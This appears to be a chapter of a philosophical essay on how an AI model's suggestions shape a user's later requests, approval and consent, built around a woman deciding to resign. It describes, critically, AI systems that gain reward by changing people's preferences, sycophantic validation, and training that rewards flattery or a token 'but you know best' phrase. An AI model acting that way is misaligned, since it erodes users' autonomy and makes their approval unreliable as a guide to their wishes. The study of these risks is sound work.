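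Providers also write guidance on interpreting requests. Askell and colleagues want Claude to interpret a request in the most plausible way and consider standards the user wouldn't think to mention. Someone who asks for a bug fix probably doesn't want the program rewritten in a different coding language. They also want Claude to ask when a request is genuinely ambiguous, and not to assume too much about what the user "really" wants.

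OpenAI's *Model Spec* (October 2025 edition) tells the assistant to consider the intent behind an instruction as well as its wording, and to use the user's history if available. When an instruction is ambiguous, the assistant should generally assume that the user wants roughly what an average, reasonable person would. This assumption is a starting estimate, which the assistant then revises based on what the user says. OpenAI has since changed the document, but the updates listed in its *Model Release Notes* for December 2025 and August 2026 mainly concern teenagers, false premises and the assistant's own limits.

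A user's history is useful for this purpose when it is independent evidence about the user. Maya's history includes the assistant's own suggestion.

### How a suggestion comes back as a request

Maya's plan goes through six steps:

1. The assistant mentions going freelance as one option among several.
2. Maya adopts the idea and develops it in her own words.
3. She forgets where it came from, as people who rework a chatbot's idea often do.
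4. She asks for a resignation letter.
5. The assistant writes the letter, and sends it when she agrees.
6. The assistant stores the request as information about her, perhaps as a note that she wants to be self-employed.

The note can then affect how the assistant reads Maya's next request and what it suggests, a feedback loop that Gutoreva and colleagues describe in personalised systems. According to *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms* (2026), personalisation targets the preferences a system currently infers, so it doesn't allow for changes in the user. If the note is wrong, the assistant may keep showing her freelance contracts, and any interest she takes in them will look like confirmation.

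The assistant can also lose track of where a plan came from. OpenAI explains that when a ChatGPT conversation becomes too long for the model to process, the system keeps only the newest and most relevant parts. A month later, the assistant might have the note about Maya's plan but no access to the exchange in which it proposed the plan.

When Maya repeats the assistant's suggestion to "go freelance" as her own request, the idea also gains authority, because OpenAI's ranking of instructions gives authority to a user's messages but none to the assistant's. That is reasonable, since otherwise nobody could act on advice. But the ranking depends on who sent a message, which doesn't show where the idea in it began.

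OpenAI asks for extra care when the origin of an instruction is unclear. In one example, a user pastes in an article about productivity that ends with an instruction to search their email for "SSN" and forward the results to a stranger. The assistant asks whether the user wants this. The question works because the user never wanted it and will say so. It wouldn't work for Maya, because she would say yes.

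### What the request is worth as evidence

Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of evidence, shows how much the suggestion matters. The numbers here are invented for illustration. Suppose that before Maya asks for anything, the assistant puts the probability that she wants to resign at 0.3. If nobody had prompted her, she would ask for a letter with probability 0.8 if she wanted to resign and 0.1 if she didn't. Her request then raises the estimate to:

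(0.3 × 0.8) / (0.3 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.1) = 0.24 / 0.31 ≈ 0.77

Now suppose the assistant raised the idea first. If Maya wants to resign, she is slightly more likely to ask, with probability 0.9. If she doesn't, she is much more likely to ask than before, with probability 0.5, because the plan is on her mind and she has put work into it. The same request now raises the estimate only to:

(0.3 × 0.9) / (0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.5) = 0.27 / 0.62 ≈ 0.44

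An assistant that ignored the effect of its own suggestion would conclude that Maya probably wants to resign, when on these numbers she probably doesn't. The strength of her request as evidence depends on how much more likely someone who wants to resign is to make it than someone who doesn't. The suggestion reduces that ratio from 8 to 1.8.

The result is sensitive to the figure of 0.5, which isn't based on any measurement. If only 0.2 of the people who didn't want to resign would ask after such a suggestion, the estimate would be 0.66. If 0.9 of them would, the request would provide no evidence and the estimate would stay at 0.3. The autocomplete experiments can't supply the figure, because they measured people's opinions after writing, not their requests for things they didn't want.

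Asking Maya "are you sure?" would probably reveal little, because whatever led her to ask for the letter is likely to lead her to confirm it. Suppose that, once she has asked for the letter, she would say yes with probability 0.95 if she wanted to resign and 0.9 if she didn't. Her "yes" would raise the estimated probability that she wants to resign from 0.44 to 0.45. An assistant that mistook her answer for a second unprompted request, independent of the first, would raise it to 0.96.

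Confirmation still catches slips, such as a letter addressed to the wrong manager. But OpenAI warns that asking users to confirm trivial actions could get them into the habit of approving everything, which would make each "yes" even less informative about what they want.

The wording of the question can also affect the answer. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) reviews decades of evidence that people often form their preferences when someone asks about them. In an experiment by Kahneman and Tversky, people favoured a medical treatment when they read about its survival rate rather than its death rate, though the probabilities were identical. An assistant could ask Maya whether she is ready to leave a job that exhausts her, or whether she is ready to give up a steady salary. Both questions describe her choice accurately, but she might answer them differently.

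A question is informative only if someone who didn't want the thing would probably answer it differently. "Would you still resign if your employer cut your hours?" is more informative than "Are you sure?"

### When the suggestion changes the want

The calculation assumes that the assistant's suggestion didn't change what Maya wants. But after a month of planning, she may really want to go freelance because the assistant suggested it. Her request would then accurately reflect what she wants, but it would be unclear whether the assistant should serve the wants she had before the suggestion or the ones she has now.

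Carroll and colleagues built a mathematical framework for this problem. It extends the Markov decision process, a standard model in which a system takes actions that move it between states, and a reward function scores each step. They add a variable, θ, for the person's cognitive state, which includes preferences, beliefs and emotions. The system's actions can change θ, and each value of θ has its own reward function, so one version of a person may score an action highly while another scores it badly. If no course of action is best by every version's scores, someone must choose which versions' scores count before deciding what the system should do.

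In their main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob doesn't want to see them and scores the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he scores each later one at +100. If the system adds up Bob's scores as he gives them, the total is positive from the third step. The system therefore gets the most reward by converting him, even if it wasn't designed to promote conspiracy theories.

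Carroll and colleagues prove a more general result for cases where a person has two possible reward functions and can move from the first to the second but not back. Suppose a system maximises the person's scores at each moment and, in the long run, can earn more reward per step after changing the person than it ever could without changing them. If it plans far enough ahead, every best plan involves changing the person. The theorem is about which plans score best under the objective, so a particular trained system might never find one. It covers good changes as well as bad ones, because influence here means any departure from how the person would have developed without the system.

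Making the system plan less far ahead removes only some of these incentives. Clickbait, for instance, attracts clicks immediately and loses the user's trust only later, so a short-sighted system has a stronger incentive to use it.

They then compare eight objectives that a designer might choose, and find trouble with each.

| Objective | How it judges the system's actions | Main trouble |
|---|---|---|
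| Real-time reward | By the person's preferences at each moment | Rewards making people easier to satisfy |
| Final reward | By the preferences the person ends up with | Ignores every earlier objection to the change |
| Initial reward | By the preferences the person started with | Can lock those preferences in, or leave the person miserable |
| Natural shifts reward | By the preferences the person would have developed without the system | Gives up on helping people develop beyond that, and can still reward influence |
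| Constrained real-time reward | By current preferences, but allowing no change to how they would have developed | Often permits only inaction |
| Myopic reward | By the immediate result alone | Can still reward quick influence, and makes the system less capable |
| Privileged reward | By one set of preferences that the designer considers correct | Requires someone to choose that set, and can still move people away from it |
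| ParetoUD | Allows only plans that every possible version of the person likes at least as much as inaction | Often permits only inaction |

Sticking to a person's original preferences can go wrong, even though it looks safest. Carroll and colleagues show this with an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet, even if it won't make him happy. Once he becomes one, he dislikes the life. A system that followed his original ambition would push him into poetry and keep encouraging him to stay, however unhappy he became.

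Initial reward would score the assistant's suggestion by what Maya wanted before she had considered freelancing. Final reward would count the suggestion as a success as long as she ended up pleased, however that came about. Carroll and colleagues think the standard training of language models from human feedback resembles final reward, because people judge replies after reading them. A model can therefore earn a good rating by flattering or persuading the person rating it.

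Carroll and colleagues examined eight objectives using simplified examples, so their results don't prove that every possible objective must fail. They concluded that a straightforward solution may not exist. They also note that the same mathematics can describe good or bad influence, depending on the situation it represents. For example, Bob's numbers would also fit a pupil who hates chess until a teacher makes them play. People can help friends whose wishes change, even without a theory of what is optimal, and Carroll and colleagues hope that AI systems could reach similarly acceptable compromises.

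Kanwal and Tran give up the search for one fixed set of preferences to serve. They want designers to regulate how AI systems affect the way people's preferences develop, for example by guarding against manipulation and keeping changes grounded in knowledge. This approach suits Maya's case better because it covers both whether she wants the plan and how she came to want it. But somebody still has to decide which changes are acceptable. One of Kanwal and Tran's tests is whether people approve of the changes on reflection, and the assistant may have influenced that approval too.

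### Wants that were already there

A good suggestion may instead reveal a want that Maya already had. She may have been unhappy as an employee for years without thinking of freelancing as an option for someone like her. Friends help each other see such options, and this is one of the best uses of an assistant.

The calculation can account for this. Suppose that, without the suggestion, Maya would ask for a letter with probability 0.2 if resigning would suit what she wants, because the idea probably wouldn't occur to her, and with probability 0.02 if resigning wouldn't suit what she wants. After the suggestion, these probabilities rise to 0.9 and 0.2. Her request now raises the estimated probability that resigning would suit what she wants from 0.3 to 0.66. The suggestion also makes her silence more informative. If she didn't ask, the estimate would fall to 0.05, compared with 0.26 if she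 had never heard the suggestion.

An assistant's suggestion makes a user's later request weaker evidence of what they want only to the extent that people ask for suggested things without wanting them. A single conversation can't show how common that is. For low-stakes choices, a provider could vary which option its assistant mentions first to similar users. If most of them asked for whichever option came first, their requests would mainly reflect the order.

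Kanwal and Tran's evidence raises a deeper doubt, because Maya may have had no definite want to reveal. If nothing in her mind settled whether she wanted to freelance before the first evening, the figure of 0.3 describes nothing. One could rescue the calculation by asking whether she would choose freelancing across a range of fair ways of raising the subject, including some that also mention a transfer or shorter hours. If she would, the want is worth calling hers, even if it took a suggestion to bring it out.

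Some of Maya's wants are also likely to be firmer than others. Kanwal and Tran distinguish immediate urges and practical goals from longer-term commitments and values, and cite research in which people kept their goals but readily changed how they pursued them. Maya complained about her hours before the assistant suggested anything, which is good evidence that she wants a different working life. Freelancing is one way to get that, so her request is better evidence that she wants her evenings back than that she wants to be self-employed.

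### When little is at stake

Most requests have lower stakes than one about resigning. If an assistant suggests adding anchovies to a sauce and the user asks for the recipe, a mistake spoils one dinner. An assistant that examined the origin of every such request would be very irritating to use.

How sure the assistant needs to be depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Suppose that sending Maya's letter does one unit of good if she wants to resign and three units of harm if she doesn't. Going by the estimate alone, the assistant should send it only if the probability that she wants to resign is above 0.75. The probability is just above that for the unprompted request, at 0.77, and well below it for the prompted one, at 0.44. If an unwanted private draft does only 0.2 units of harm, writing it is worthwhile at any probability above 0.17, so the assistant can write it in either case.

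OpenAI already asks its assistant to prefer actions that are easy to reverse. If a user wants old promotional emails deleted, the assistant might offer to archive them instead. This handles many cases, but it concerns effects on the user's files and accounts. Maya can delete a draft in a second, but deleting it won't undo how a month of planning has changed what she hopes for.

Small requests also add up. Kanwal and Tran describe how a weekend of YouTube recommendations can turn a casual listener into an obsessed fan, though each video is easy to skip. If an assistant stores every small request as a preference, it may build a detailed picture of a user from choices that it prompted and that the user never had reason to reconsider.

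### Requests as instructions

Maya's request is also an instruction, which can give the assistant a reason to act even where the request is weak evidence of what she wants. Customers get to choose their own meals, so a waiter brings the dish a customer ordered even if the customer ordered it only because the waiter recommended it.

Both providers recognise this second role. Askell and colleagues say that if a user wants a bug fixed in a way Claude disagrees with, Claude can voice its concerns but should try to fix it the user's way. OpenAI compares the assistant to a conscientious employee who may push back politely but respects the user's final decisions. OpenAI says elsewhere that it wants models to follow instructions from the company, developers and users, and that benefiting humanity is the company's goal rather than one for models to pursue on their own.

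To judge Maya's request as evidence of what she wants, the assistant needs to know what else could have led her to make it. To judge it as an instruction, the assistant needs to know whether the decision is hers, whether her meaning is clear and whether she has changed her mind. Lying to her would undermine the request in both roles. If the assistant frightened her into resigning by inventing news of layoffs, it could hardly claim to be following her instructions. An honest suggestion that she later forgot would make her request weaker evidence of what she wants, but the request would still be a valid instruction.

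If weak evidence did cancel an instruction, an assistant would gain the power to discount any wish of Maya's by suggesting it before she did. She would then have to prove that an idea was her own before the assistant would act on it, which few people could do even for their most ordinary decisions.

So the assistant should write the letter. Sending it is more serious, and should depend on whether her consent is valid. The assistant has much less reason to do things Maya didn't ask for, such as approaching clients on her behalf or recording that she values independence over security. Her instruction doesn't cover those, so the only basis for them would be what her request reveals about her, and the assistant helped produce that request.

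## Whether approval still shows what a person values

Besides asking for a letter, Maya has thought about freelancing for a month and is glad that she wants to do it. This reflective endorsement seems to be better evidence of what she values than her request, since people often ask for things on impulse, while a month of approval is rarely impulsive. Whether it is better evidence depends partly on what makes a desire someone's own, and on whether her reflection was a separate check on the assistant's suggestion or just another effect of it.

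### What makes a desire someone's own

In *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), the philosopher Harry Frankfurt observes that people have desires about their desires. He imagines two addicts with the same craving. One hates it and struggles against it, while the other is glad to have it and would try to restore it if it faded. Frankfurt thinks the craving belongs to the willing addict, whereas the unwilling one is more like someone moved by an outside force. On this account, a desire is a person's own if they identify with it on reflection, however they came to have it.

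There are good reasons to leave out the past. Nobody chooses their parents or their temperament, so if desires with unchosen origins didn't count, few desires would. The account also explains how people can come to accept a trait they were once ashamed to have inherited. Maya easily meets the account's standard, because she wants to freelance and would rather be someone who wants that than someone who puts up with her hours.

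Whatever produces a desire can also produce approval of it. Gary Watson objected in 1975 that a desire about a desire is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should have special authority. Frankfurt later accepted that a manipulator could give someone a new character, and that this person would still be responsible for acting on it. His position is consistent, but it means that checking whether people approve of their desires can't detect manipulation. If an assistant changed both what Maya wanted and how she felt about wanting it, she would still pass the test of approval.

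Alfred Mele argues in *Autonomous Agents* (1995) that whether a person's values are her own depends partly on how she acquired them. In his example, Ann is a philosopher who works very long hours because she decided, after much thought, that she wanted such a life. Her colleague Beth has other interests and works less. Their dean hires brainwashers, who instill Ann's values in Beth overnight. Beth wakes up, considers her new values and approves of them as fully as Ann approves of hers. If Ann's values are her own and Beth's are not, the difference must lie in how they acquired them. According to Mele, Beth's values are not her own because the brainwashers bypassed her ability to assess and revise her values.

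Maya's case is very different from Beth's because Maya assessed the suggestion and could have rejected it. But she could assess only the options that occurred to her. If nobody mentioned a transfer to another team and she didn't think of one, her approval doesn't show that she preferred the suggestion to a transfer.

John Christman's *Autonomy and Personal History* (1991) sets a gentler historical test. A desire fails if the person resisted the process that produced it, or would have resisted had they paid attention to that process. Their reflection must also be minimally rational, uninhibited and free of self-deception. Someone who became a doctor because of a casual remark can pass, as long as they can look back on the remark without objecting. Maya might watch a replay of her first evening and be surprised but not object. But if the assistant has also influenced how she judges its influence,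 her lack of objection counts for less.

A different approach again ignores how a commitment formed and looks at how people answer for it. Andrea Westlund defends a version in *Rethinking Relational Autonomy* (2009), where self-government requires being ready to answer people who challenge one's commitments. Suppose a colleague asks Maya why she doesn't just ask for shorter hours. If she can explain, and would reconsider on hearing that two likely clients had frozen their budgets, it seems odd to deny that the plan is hers. This approach also has a practical advantage, because people are so poor at remembering where their ideas came from.

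Asking people for their reasons is a weaker test of what they value if the assistant supplies the answers. Maya could defend her plan to freelance by repeating a good case she had read on her screen the night before. Being able to give reasons is therefore weaker evidence than being able to respond to them. If her plan stays the same whatever she learns about clients, savings or health insurance, she is only repeating the case she read.

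These theories disagree about what makes a plan a person's own, but whichever is right, a provider that uses approval as evidence has to consider how the user came to approve, just as it does with requests. Even if Frankfurt is right and the plan is fully Maya's, her approval doesn't show that she would have valued freelancing without the assistant, or that the assistant served her well by suggesting it.

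### Reflecting with the same assistant

Suppose Maya had talked the plan over with the assistant every night of that month. In those conversations, she might have raised her doubts, heard the replies and grown comfortable with the idea. By the end, she would identify with the plan, see nothing wrong with how it arose and have an answer to every challenge. She would meet the conditions of all these theories, but the assistant would have helped produce each result.

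The assistant might argue against itself if she asked. Askell and colleagues want Claude to offer balanced perspectives and encourage independent thinking, and a good list of objections would be useful whoever wrote it. But when Sharma and colleagues examined conversations that could distort users' beliefs, the most common mechanism was sycophantic validation, in which the assistant emphatically agreed with what the user already thought. Users often asked for that agreement and built on it.

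Cheng and Song (2026), in *When the Loop Closes*, describe an extreme case. To help with self-regulation, one of them built a system of instructions for a language model, including a detailed file on the builder's own values and attachments. Within 48 hours of finishing it, this person was letting the model make decisions and answering criticism with text it had written. The person could still describe what was happening, but used that insight to defend the arrangement. Recovery came only after someone interrupted the sessions and the person slept. This is one self-reported case, and Cheng and Song say they can't rule out the person's bipolar disorder as a cause. It illustrates how someone could describe their situation clearly and still judge it badly, but it doesn't show how often that happens.

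A simple calculation shows what is lost when a check depends on what it checks. The numbers are invented. Suppose that, judging afresh, Maya would approve of the plan with probability 0.8 if it suited her values and 0.2 if it didn't. Suppose also that with probability *c* she doesn't judge afresh, and only repeats the favourable view she already has. Her probability of approving is then:

*c* + 0.8(1 − *c*) if the plan suits her values

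*c* + 0.2(1 − *c*) if it doesn't

If the chance that the plan suits her starts at 0.5, her approval raises it to 0.8 when *c* is zero, to 0.6 when *c* is 0.5, and to only 0.52 when *c* is 0.9. Her disapproval lowers it to 0.2 for any *c* below 1, because a "no" can only come from a fresh judgment.

Reflection can be worthwhile without being fully independent, but it needs a real chance of ending in "no". A month of conversations that could only have ended in approval adds no evidence of what a person values. The calculation assumes that any repeated view is favourable, which may be too simple. If Maya logged on in a gloomy mood one night and the assistant agreed with her pessimism, her "no" would be unreliable too.

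People have never been able to reflect independently of everything that shaped them. They judge their upbringing using values they got from it, in a language other people taught them. The most they can do is test some of their convictions against others and listen to people who disagree.

People usually have varied influences, which helps their approval reflect what they value. Maya's partner, her bank and a former colleague who freelances will overlook different things, and none of them got their view of freelancing from the others. If someone grew up in a closed community and heard about its leader only from the leader's followers, most people would give less weight to that person's approval of the leader, however sincere. An assistant can create a small version of the same problem if it suggests a plan, supplies the facts about it and also hears the user's doubts. Asking a second assistant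 may help less than it seems to, because different models learn from much of the same text.

A reasonable standard is that Maya should have checked the plan against at least one source that did not depend on the assistant's description of it and could have led her to drop it. Talking to the former colleague would meet this standard, and an honest look at her bank statements might too.

### Defending choices one never made

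Experiments on choice blindness give another reason to be careful about treating approval as evidence of what a person values. Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues first reported the effect in 2005. They showed people pairs of face photographs and asked which face was more attractive. On some trials they used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, then asked them to explain their choice. According to *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025), participants pointed out the switch on only 13% of those trials. On most of the others, they gave reasons for a choice they hadn't made.

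Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tried this with moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate their agreement with 12 statements, such as whether governments should monitor email to fight crime. A slip of paper with the original wording then stuck to the back of the clipboard, exposing statements with the opposite meaning. Participants read three of their answers aloud and explained them, although two now expressed the reverse of their stated views. They corrected slightly under half of the reversals, and 69% of the participants accepted at least one. Many argued clearly for the opposite of what they had marked minutes before.

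The more strongly people had agreed or disagreed, the more likely they were to notice a reversal, but even at the ends of the scale they missed almost a third. People who said they had strong moral opinions in general were no better at noticing reversals than anyone else.

Grassi and colleagues doubt that people are as blind as this suggests. They had 41 participants choose between photographs and switched eight of each person's choices. Participants mentioned 56% of the switches at the time. After the researchers explained the trick and showed them all the pairs, participants identified 84%. Ten people who had said nothing about the switches during the experiment identified nearly seven of their eight on average, and nine of them said they had thought the wrong pictures were part of the experiment. Participants' pupils also widened after switches they didn't mention, as pupils tend to do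 when people are surprised.

These results weaken the claim that people don't know what they chose, but they don't refute the moral survey. Grassi and colleagues gave people five seconds to look at each picture and used no sleight of hand, whereas Hall and colleagues hid the change well, and few of their participants said, when asked afterwards, that anything had seemed wrong. Rates of noticing vary widely between studies. In *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, participants noticed about 40% of switches, and the rate rose from the first switch to the third.

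Either way, many participants explained choices they hadn't made. Eight of the ten who kept quiet in Grassi and colleagues' experiment said they had given reasons for the wrong picture. Some knew it was wrong and some may not have, but a listener would have heard a plausible explanation from either group. So Maya's fluent account of why she wants to freelance doesn't prove that those reasons led her to the plan.

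However, the experiments don't show that her approval is meaningless. Participants defended options they had rejected seconds or minutes earlier, with nothing at stake. Maya never rejected freelancing, and she worked on the plan for a month. Reasons that someone finds after making a choice can also be good ones. People often take a job by chance and discover later why it suits them.

The closest match to these experiments is an assistant that misreports what a user said earlier. In the moral survey, the experimenter read the altered answer back as a question, starting with words such as "so you do agree that". An assistant with a faulty note might similarly tell Maya that a certain contract would suit her because she values independence over security. If she had said the reverse, the experiments suggest that she might still accept the summary and defend it. *Manipulation Detection and Preference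 Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014) cites evidence that people also come to like the switched option more, at least seconds later. None of these studies tested an assistant's summaries, so Maya's response remains a prediction.

### What users approved of in conversations with Claude

The largest body of evidence on approval in ordinary use comes from Sharma and colleagues, who examined 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. Claude models screened the conversations and rated them from none to severe for three kinds of distortion, so no researcher had to read private messages. The frequencies in the table come from Anthropic's summary of the study.

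| Kind of potential distortion | What it involves | A severe case | Severe cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reality | The conversation could lead the user to false beliefs | The assistant confirms a delusion or invents information | About 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgment | The user hands moral judgments, and questions about what matters, to the assistant | The user trusts only the assistant's ethical guidance | About 1 in 2,100 |
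| Action | The user hands over decisions or actions that express their values | The user hands over many decisions in different areas of life | About 1 in 6,000 |

Anthropic explains the three kinds using the example of someone deciding whether to quit a job. Claude might give this person false ideas about which other roles would suit them. It might lead them to put job titles or pay ahead of the creative work they care about. Or it might draft a cover letter that leaves out what motivates them, and they then send it unchanged.

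Severe cases were rare, but mild cases of each kind of distortion occurred in 1 in 50 to 1 in 70 conversations. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for at least one kind, compared with under 1% of those about software development.

These rates measure potential harm, not confirmed harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient's treatment and understanding of their own health. That power could distort the patient's choices, but it does no damage if the doctor's decisions match what the patient considers to be in their interest. The researchers also looked for signs of actual distortion, such as regret or action based on a false belief. They found signs of adopted false beliefs in 0.048% of conversations and of distorted actions in 0.018%, but no confirmed case of a distorted value judgment.

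That last result offers limited reassurance, because the researchers could see only one conversation at a time and relied on users to reveal the problem in it. Someone who hadn't noticed their values shifting would have no reason to complain. The method is therefore weakest at detecting the kind of distortion that matters most here, because it too depends on what users think on reflection.

Claude also judged conversations with Claude, which raises the same worry about independent checks. Sharma and colleagues compared its ratings with people's, and more than 95% fell within one level of the human rating. That is a fairly loose match on a four-level scale, since a rating of "moderate" counts as agreeing with "severe". This result supports the general pattern better than the exact rates.

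Maya's first evening would probably count as mild at most, because she heard one suggestion among several and kept the decision for herself. The study mainly covers people who repeatedly ask what to do and accept the answer with little pushback, which often comes close to automatic endorsement. It doesn't measure how many people adopt an idea, develop it and forget where it came from. This kind of forgetting may be far more common than severe distortion, and much of it may be harmless.

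### Ratings as a guide to training

The above-average ratings for potentially distorting conversations, which held for all three kinds of distortion, come from a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Ratings fell below average when users showed signs of having made a judgment or taken an action that didn't reflect their values. But conversations in which users adopted false beliefs still got good ratings.

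These ratings don't show that users changed their minds after acting, because the researchers compared different conversations and no one rated the same advice twice. The researchers also used regret as one of the signs of distorted judgments and actions, so it isn't surprising that those conversations got low ratings. The exception is more informative, because people who have accepted a false belief judge the conversation by that belief, which can lead them to approve of it.

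Users' approval of bad influence matters because providers use it in training. Sharma and colleagues tested a preference model, which scores an assistant's replies. They wrote 360 prompts designed to lead an assistant to take over the user's judgment, had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 32 replies to each, and used the preference model to pick the highest-scoring ones. Selecting replies this way did not much change the share that were disempowering. The raw thumbs-up figures would suggest a worse result, but this one still means that a model trained on approval won't reliably correct the problem.

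The test also shows how superficial a remedy could be. The model that classified the replies sometimes classified identical advice differently because one version added a phrase such as "but you know best". If training rewarded that phrase, the assistant would learn to add it without changing the advice it gave Maya.

Collecting ratings later would catch some regrets, such as those of people who wish they hadn't sent a message. But it would do little in Maya's case. After a month she is happier with the suggested plan than she was on the evening she got it, and her approval could reflect either how well the plan suits her or how thoroughly she has absorbed it.

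### What Anthropic asks people to approve

The constitution's standard for reliance is whether the person would endorse it on reflection, rather than whether they approve of it in the moment. Askell and colleagues give the example of someone who asks for code and doesn't want to learn how to write it. If someone relies on Claude for emotional support, Claude can give it while showing that it cares about the person having other support in their life.

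The standard works well for the programmer, because getting code from Claude does little to change what they think about learning to program, and their reflection is therefore a fairly independent check. It works much less well for someone who relies on Claude for the reflection itself. If Maya had used Claude every night to work out what she wanted, she might sincerely approve of doing so, but the practice would have helped to produce that approval. Claude also usually has to predict what the person would think on reflection, so a standard meant to protect the person's judgment depends on Claude's.

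Other parts of the constitution rely less on approval. One says it is a red flag if Claude expects someone to be upset on learning how it was trying to influence them, which is close to Christman's test. Another says that trust in an AI is healthy only if that trust depends on how reliable the AI is. A user who approves of everything could still fail this second standard by continuing to trust the assistant after it had been wrong several times. The second standard is the better safeguard for someone whose approval is in doubt, though it is easier to apply to facts such as train times than to advice about how to live.

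### Two tests of Maya's approval

One way to test Maya's approval is to tell her where the plan came from and see whether she still approves. The test takes little effort and leaves the decision with her. It also reveals when the source gives her a reason to object. For example, if a company that sells accounting software to freelancers had paid for the suggestion, she might well feel differently about her month of planning.

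But this test measures Maya's attitude to the source, not the source's effect on her. Labelling political messages as AI-written did not make them noticeably less persuasive, and Maya could likewise say "so what?" and remain just as influenced. She could also fail the test for a poor reason, such as embarrassment that a chatbot had thought of the idea first. The wording matters too, since "You complained about your hours, and freelancing was one of several ideas I mentioned" is likely to get a calmer reaction than "an AI talked you into this".

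The other test is whether she would approve after thinking without the assistant. She might take two weeks away from it, talk to the former colleague and find out whether other firms offer better hours. She might learn what the assistant left out, and she would see whether her enthusiasm lasts without regular encouragement.

Time away from the assistant isn't enough by itself. In the original story, Maya did much of her thinking alone, but about a plan that was already in her head. During those two weeks, she needs other information and other people more than silence. The test can also be unfair to someone who thinks well with an assistant and badly without one, just as it would be unfair to ask Otto to make an important decision without his notebook. Someone who relies on an assistant in this way could keep the figures it had worked out and set aside only its advice.

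The tests can give different results. Maya might not mind learning where the plan came from, but lose interest in it after ten days on holiday without the assistant. Her approval apparently depended on their conversations, which the first test didn't reveal. Or she might drop the plan in embarrassment when she learns its source, then hear her former colleague describe an ordinary working week and find that she wants it after all. If she had relied on the first test alone, she would have given up something she values.

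Thinking without the assistant is therefore the better guide to what Maya values. Her reaction to learning that the idea came from the assistant shows whether she accepts how she was influenced, and she may be entitled to know this even if it doesn't change her mind. Two weeks of thinking without the assistant is too much trouble for a recipe or a holiday booking, but it is a small delay before giving up a salary. If Maya still wanted to freelance after those two weeks and some good objections, the assistant's suggestion would be a weak reason to doubt her.

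## Informed consent to what the assistant does

When Maya tells the assistant to send her resignation letter, she gives it permission as well as evidence of what she wants. But she has forgotten that the assistant suggested the plan, and it is not obvious that someone can give valid permission for an act while mistaken about whose idea it was.

### What makes consent valid

Most thinking about informed consent comes from medicine. *The Concepts of Informed Consent and Competence*, a chapter of Ruth Faden and Tom Beauchamp's 1986 book on the subject, lists five elements on which the literature largely agrees: the person is competent to decide, receives the relevant information, understands it, acts voluntarily and consents.

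Faden and Beauchamp reject this list as a definition, because a doctor who needs an operation may already know everything relevant and can then give informed consent without being told anything. On their account, people give informed consent when they intentionally authorise someone to act, with substantial understanding and without substantial control by others. Someone who authorises an act takes on responsibility for it and gives someone else the right to carry it out. A child who submits to a school principal's punishment hasn't authorised it, and a patient who simply obeys the doctor may not have authorised the treatment.

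Institutions also use "informed consent" to mean any consent that satisfies their rules, which isn't always the same as real authorisation. Faden and Beauchamp imagine Carol, a well-informed nineteen-year-old who decides to give her twin a kidney in a state where the legal age for consenting to surgery is twenty-one. She has authorised the operation, but her consent has no legal effect. They also describe a North Carolina statute under which a signed form can count as valid consent even if the patient didn't understand it, as long as a reasonable person would have. Similarly, clicking an assistant's confirmation button could count as consent even if the user didn't understand what they were approving.

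The encyclopedia entry *Informed Consent* (Beauchamp and Faden, 1995) gives a longer list, which Beauchamp drew up with James Childress. It separates deciding on a plan from authorising it, and adds recommending one. Patients usually know that the doctor recommended the operation, and can allow for this by getting a second opinion. Maya thinks she came up with the plan herself, so she makes no such allowance.

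Faden and Beauchamp reserve the term "informed consent" for medicine and research, though they accept that the idea could apply more widely. In *The Code That Binds Us*, Manzini, Keeling and colleagues (2024) ask the same questions about AI assistants: who has the capacity to consent, when consent is voluntary and what information it requires.

### Maya's "yes, send it"

Competence is the ability to do a particular task, so a patient may be competent to consent to a simple procedure but not to a complicated one. People ordinarily forget where some of their ideas came from, so forgetting this does not mean Maya is not competent to decide about her job.

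The assistant also disclosed its suggestion, in a sense, because Maya read it on her screen a month earlier. But a surgeon who explained a risk in March would normally mention it again before operating in April, since patients forget. The old conversation shows that the assistant hid nothing at the time, but Maya may since have forgotten what it suggested.

Her understanding is most at risk. She knows what the letter says, who will receive it and that her salary will stop. But the assistant suggested freelancing and later agreed with its own suggestion, while she believes that the idea was hers. She may therefore be counting one opinion twice, as her own judgment and as the assistant's. If the assistant's agreement matters to her, she is wrong about how much support the plan has, as well as about where it came from.

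A suggestion doesn't become control because the user forgets its source. Beauchamp and Faden say that consent fails when influences "engineer the outcome", and one honest suggestion among several doesn't do that. But forgetting does make control harder to notice. If the assistant had steered every conversation towards resignation, a user who remembered this could discount its advice or ask someone else. Maya, having forgotten, would think the idea was her own.

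Her authorisation is intact because she means to give permission, knows that the assistant will send the letter and accepts responsibility for it. Close integration could threaten authorisation in another way. Manzini and colleagues suggest that users may sometimes see an assistant as an extension of themselves. A user who experiences the assistant's question as one of their own thoughts might say yes without realising that they are letting something else act, even if they remember the original suggestion perfectly.

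Faden and Beauchamp would not make the plan's origin a further condition of consent. They call it "a matter of indifference where or how the proposal being authorized originates". They were arguing against the view that doctors and patients must reach decisions together, and didn't discuss patients who mistake the doctor's proposal for their own, but their principle still seems right. Maya's mistake about the plan's origin affects her consent only if it makes her misunderstand something important or hides from her that she is being controlled. In this story, the most likely problem is the double counting, which the assistant could correct in a sentence before it sends the letter.

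### Agreeing at the start

People can consent when they begin relying on an assistant, when it asks permission for a particular act, or after it has acted. Consent at the start can be very broad. Faden and Beauchamp allow that a patient could authorise a doctor to make every treatment decision. Maya could likewise let an assistant answer her email as it sees fit, though nobody can know in advance which emails will arrive. She can judge later whether it answered as she wanted, and withdraw her permission if it didn't.

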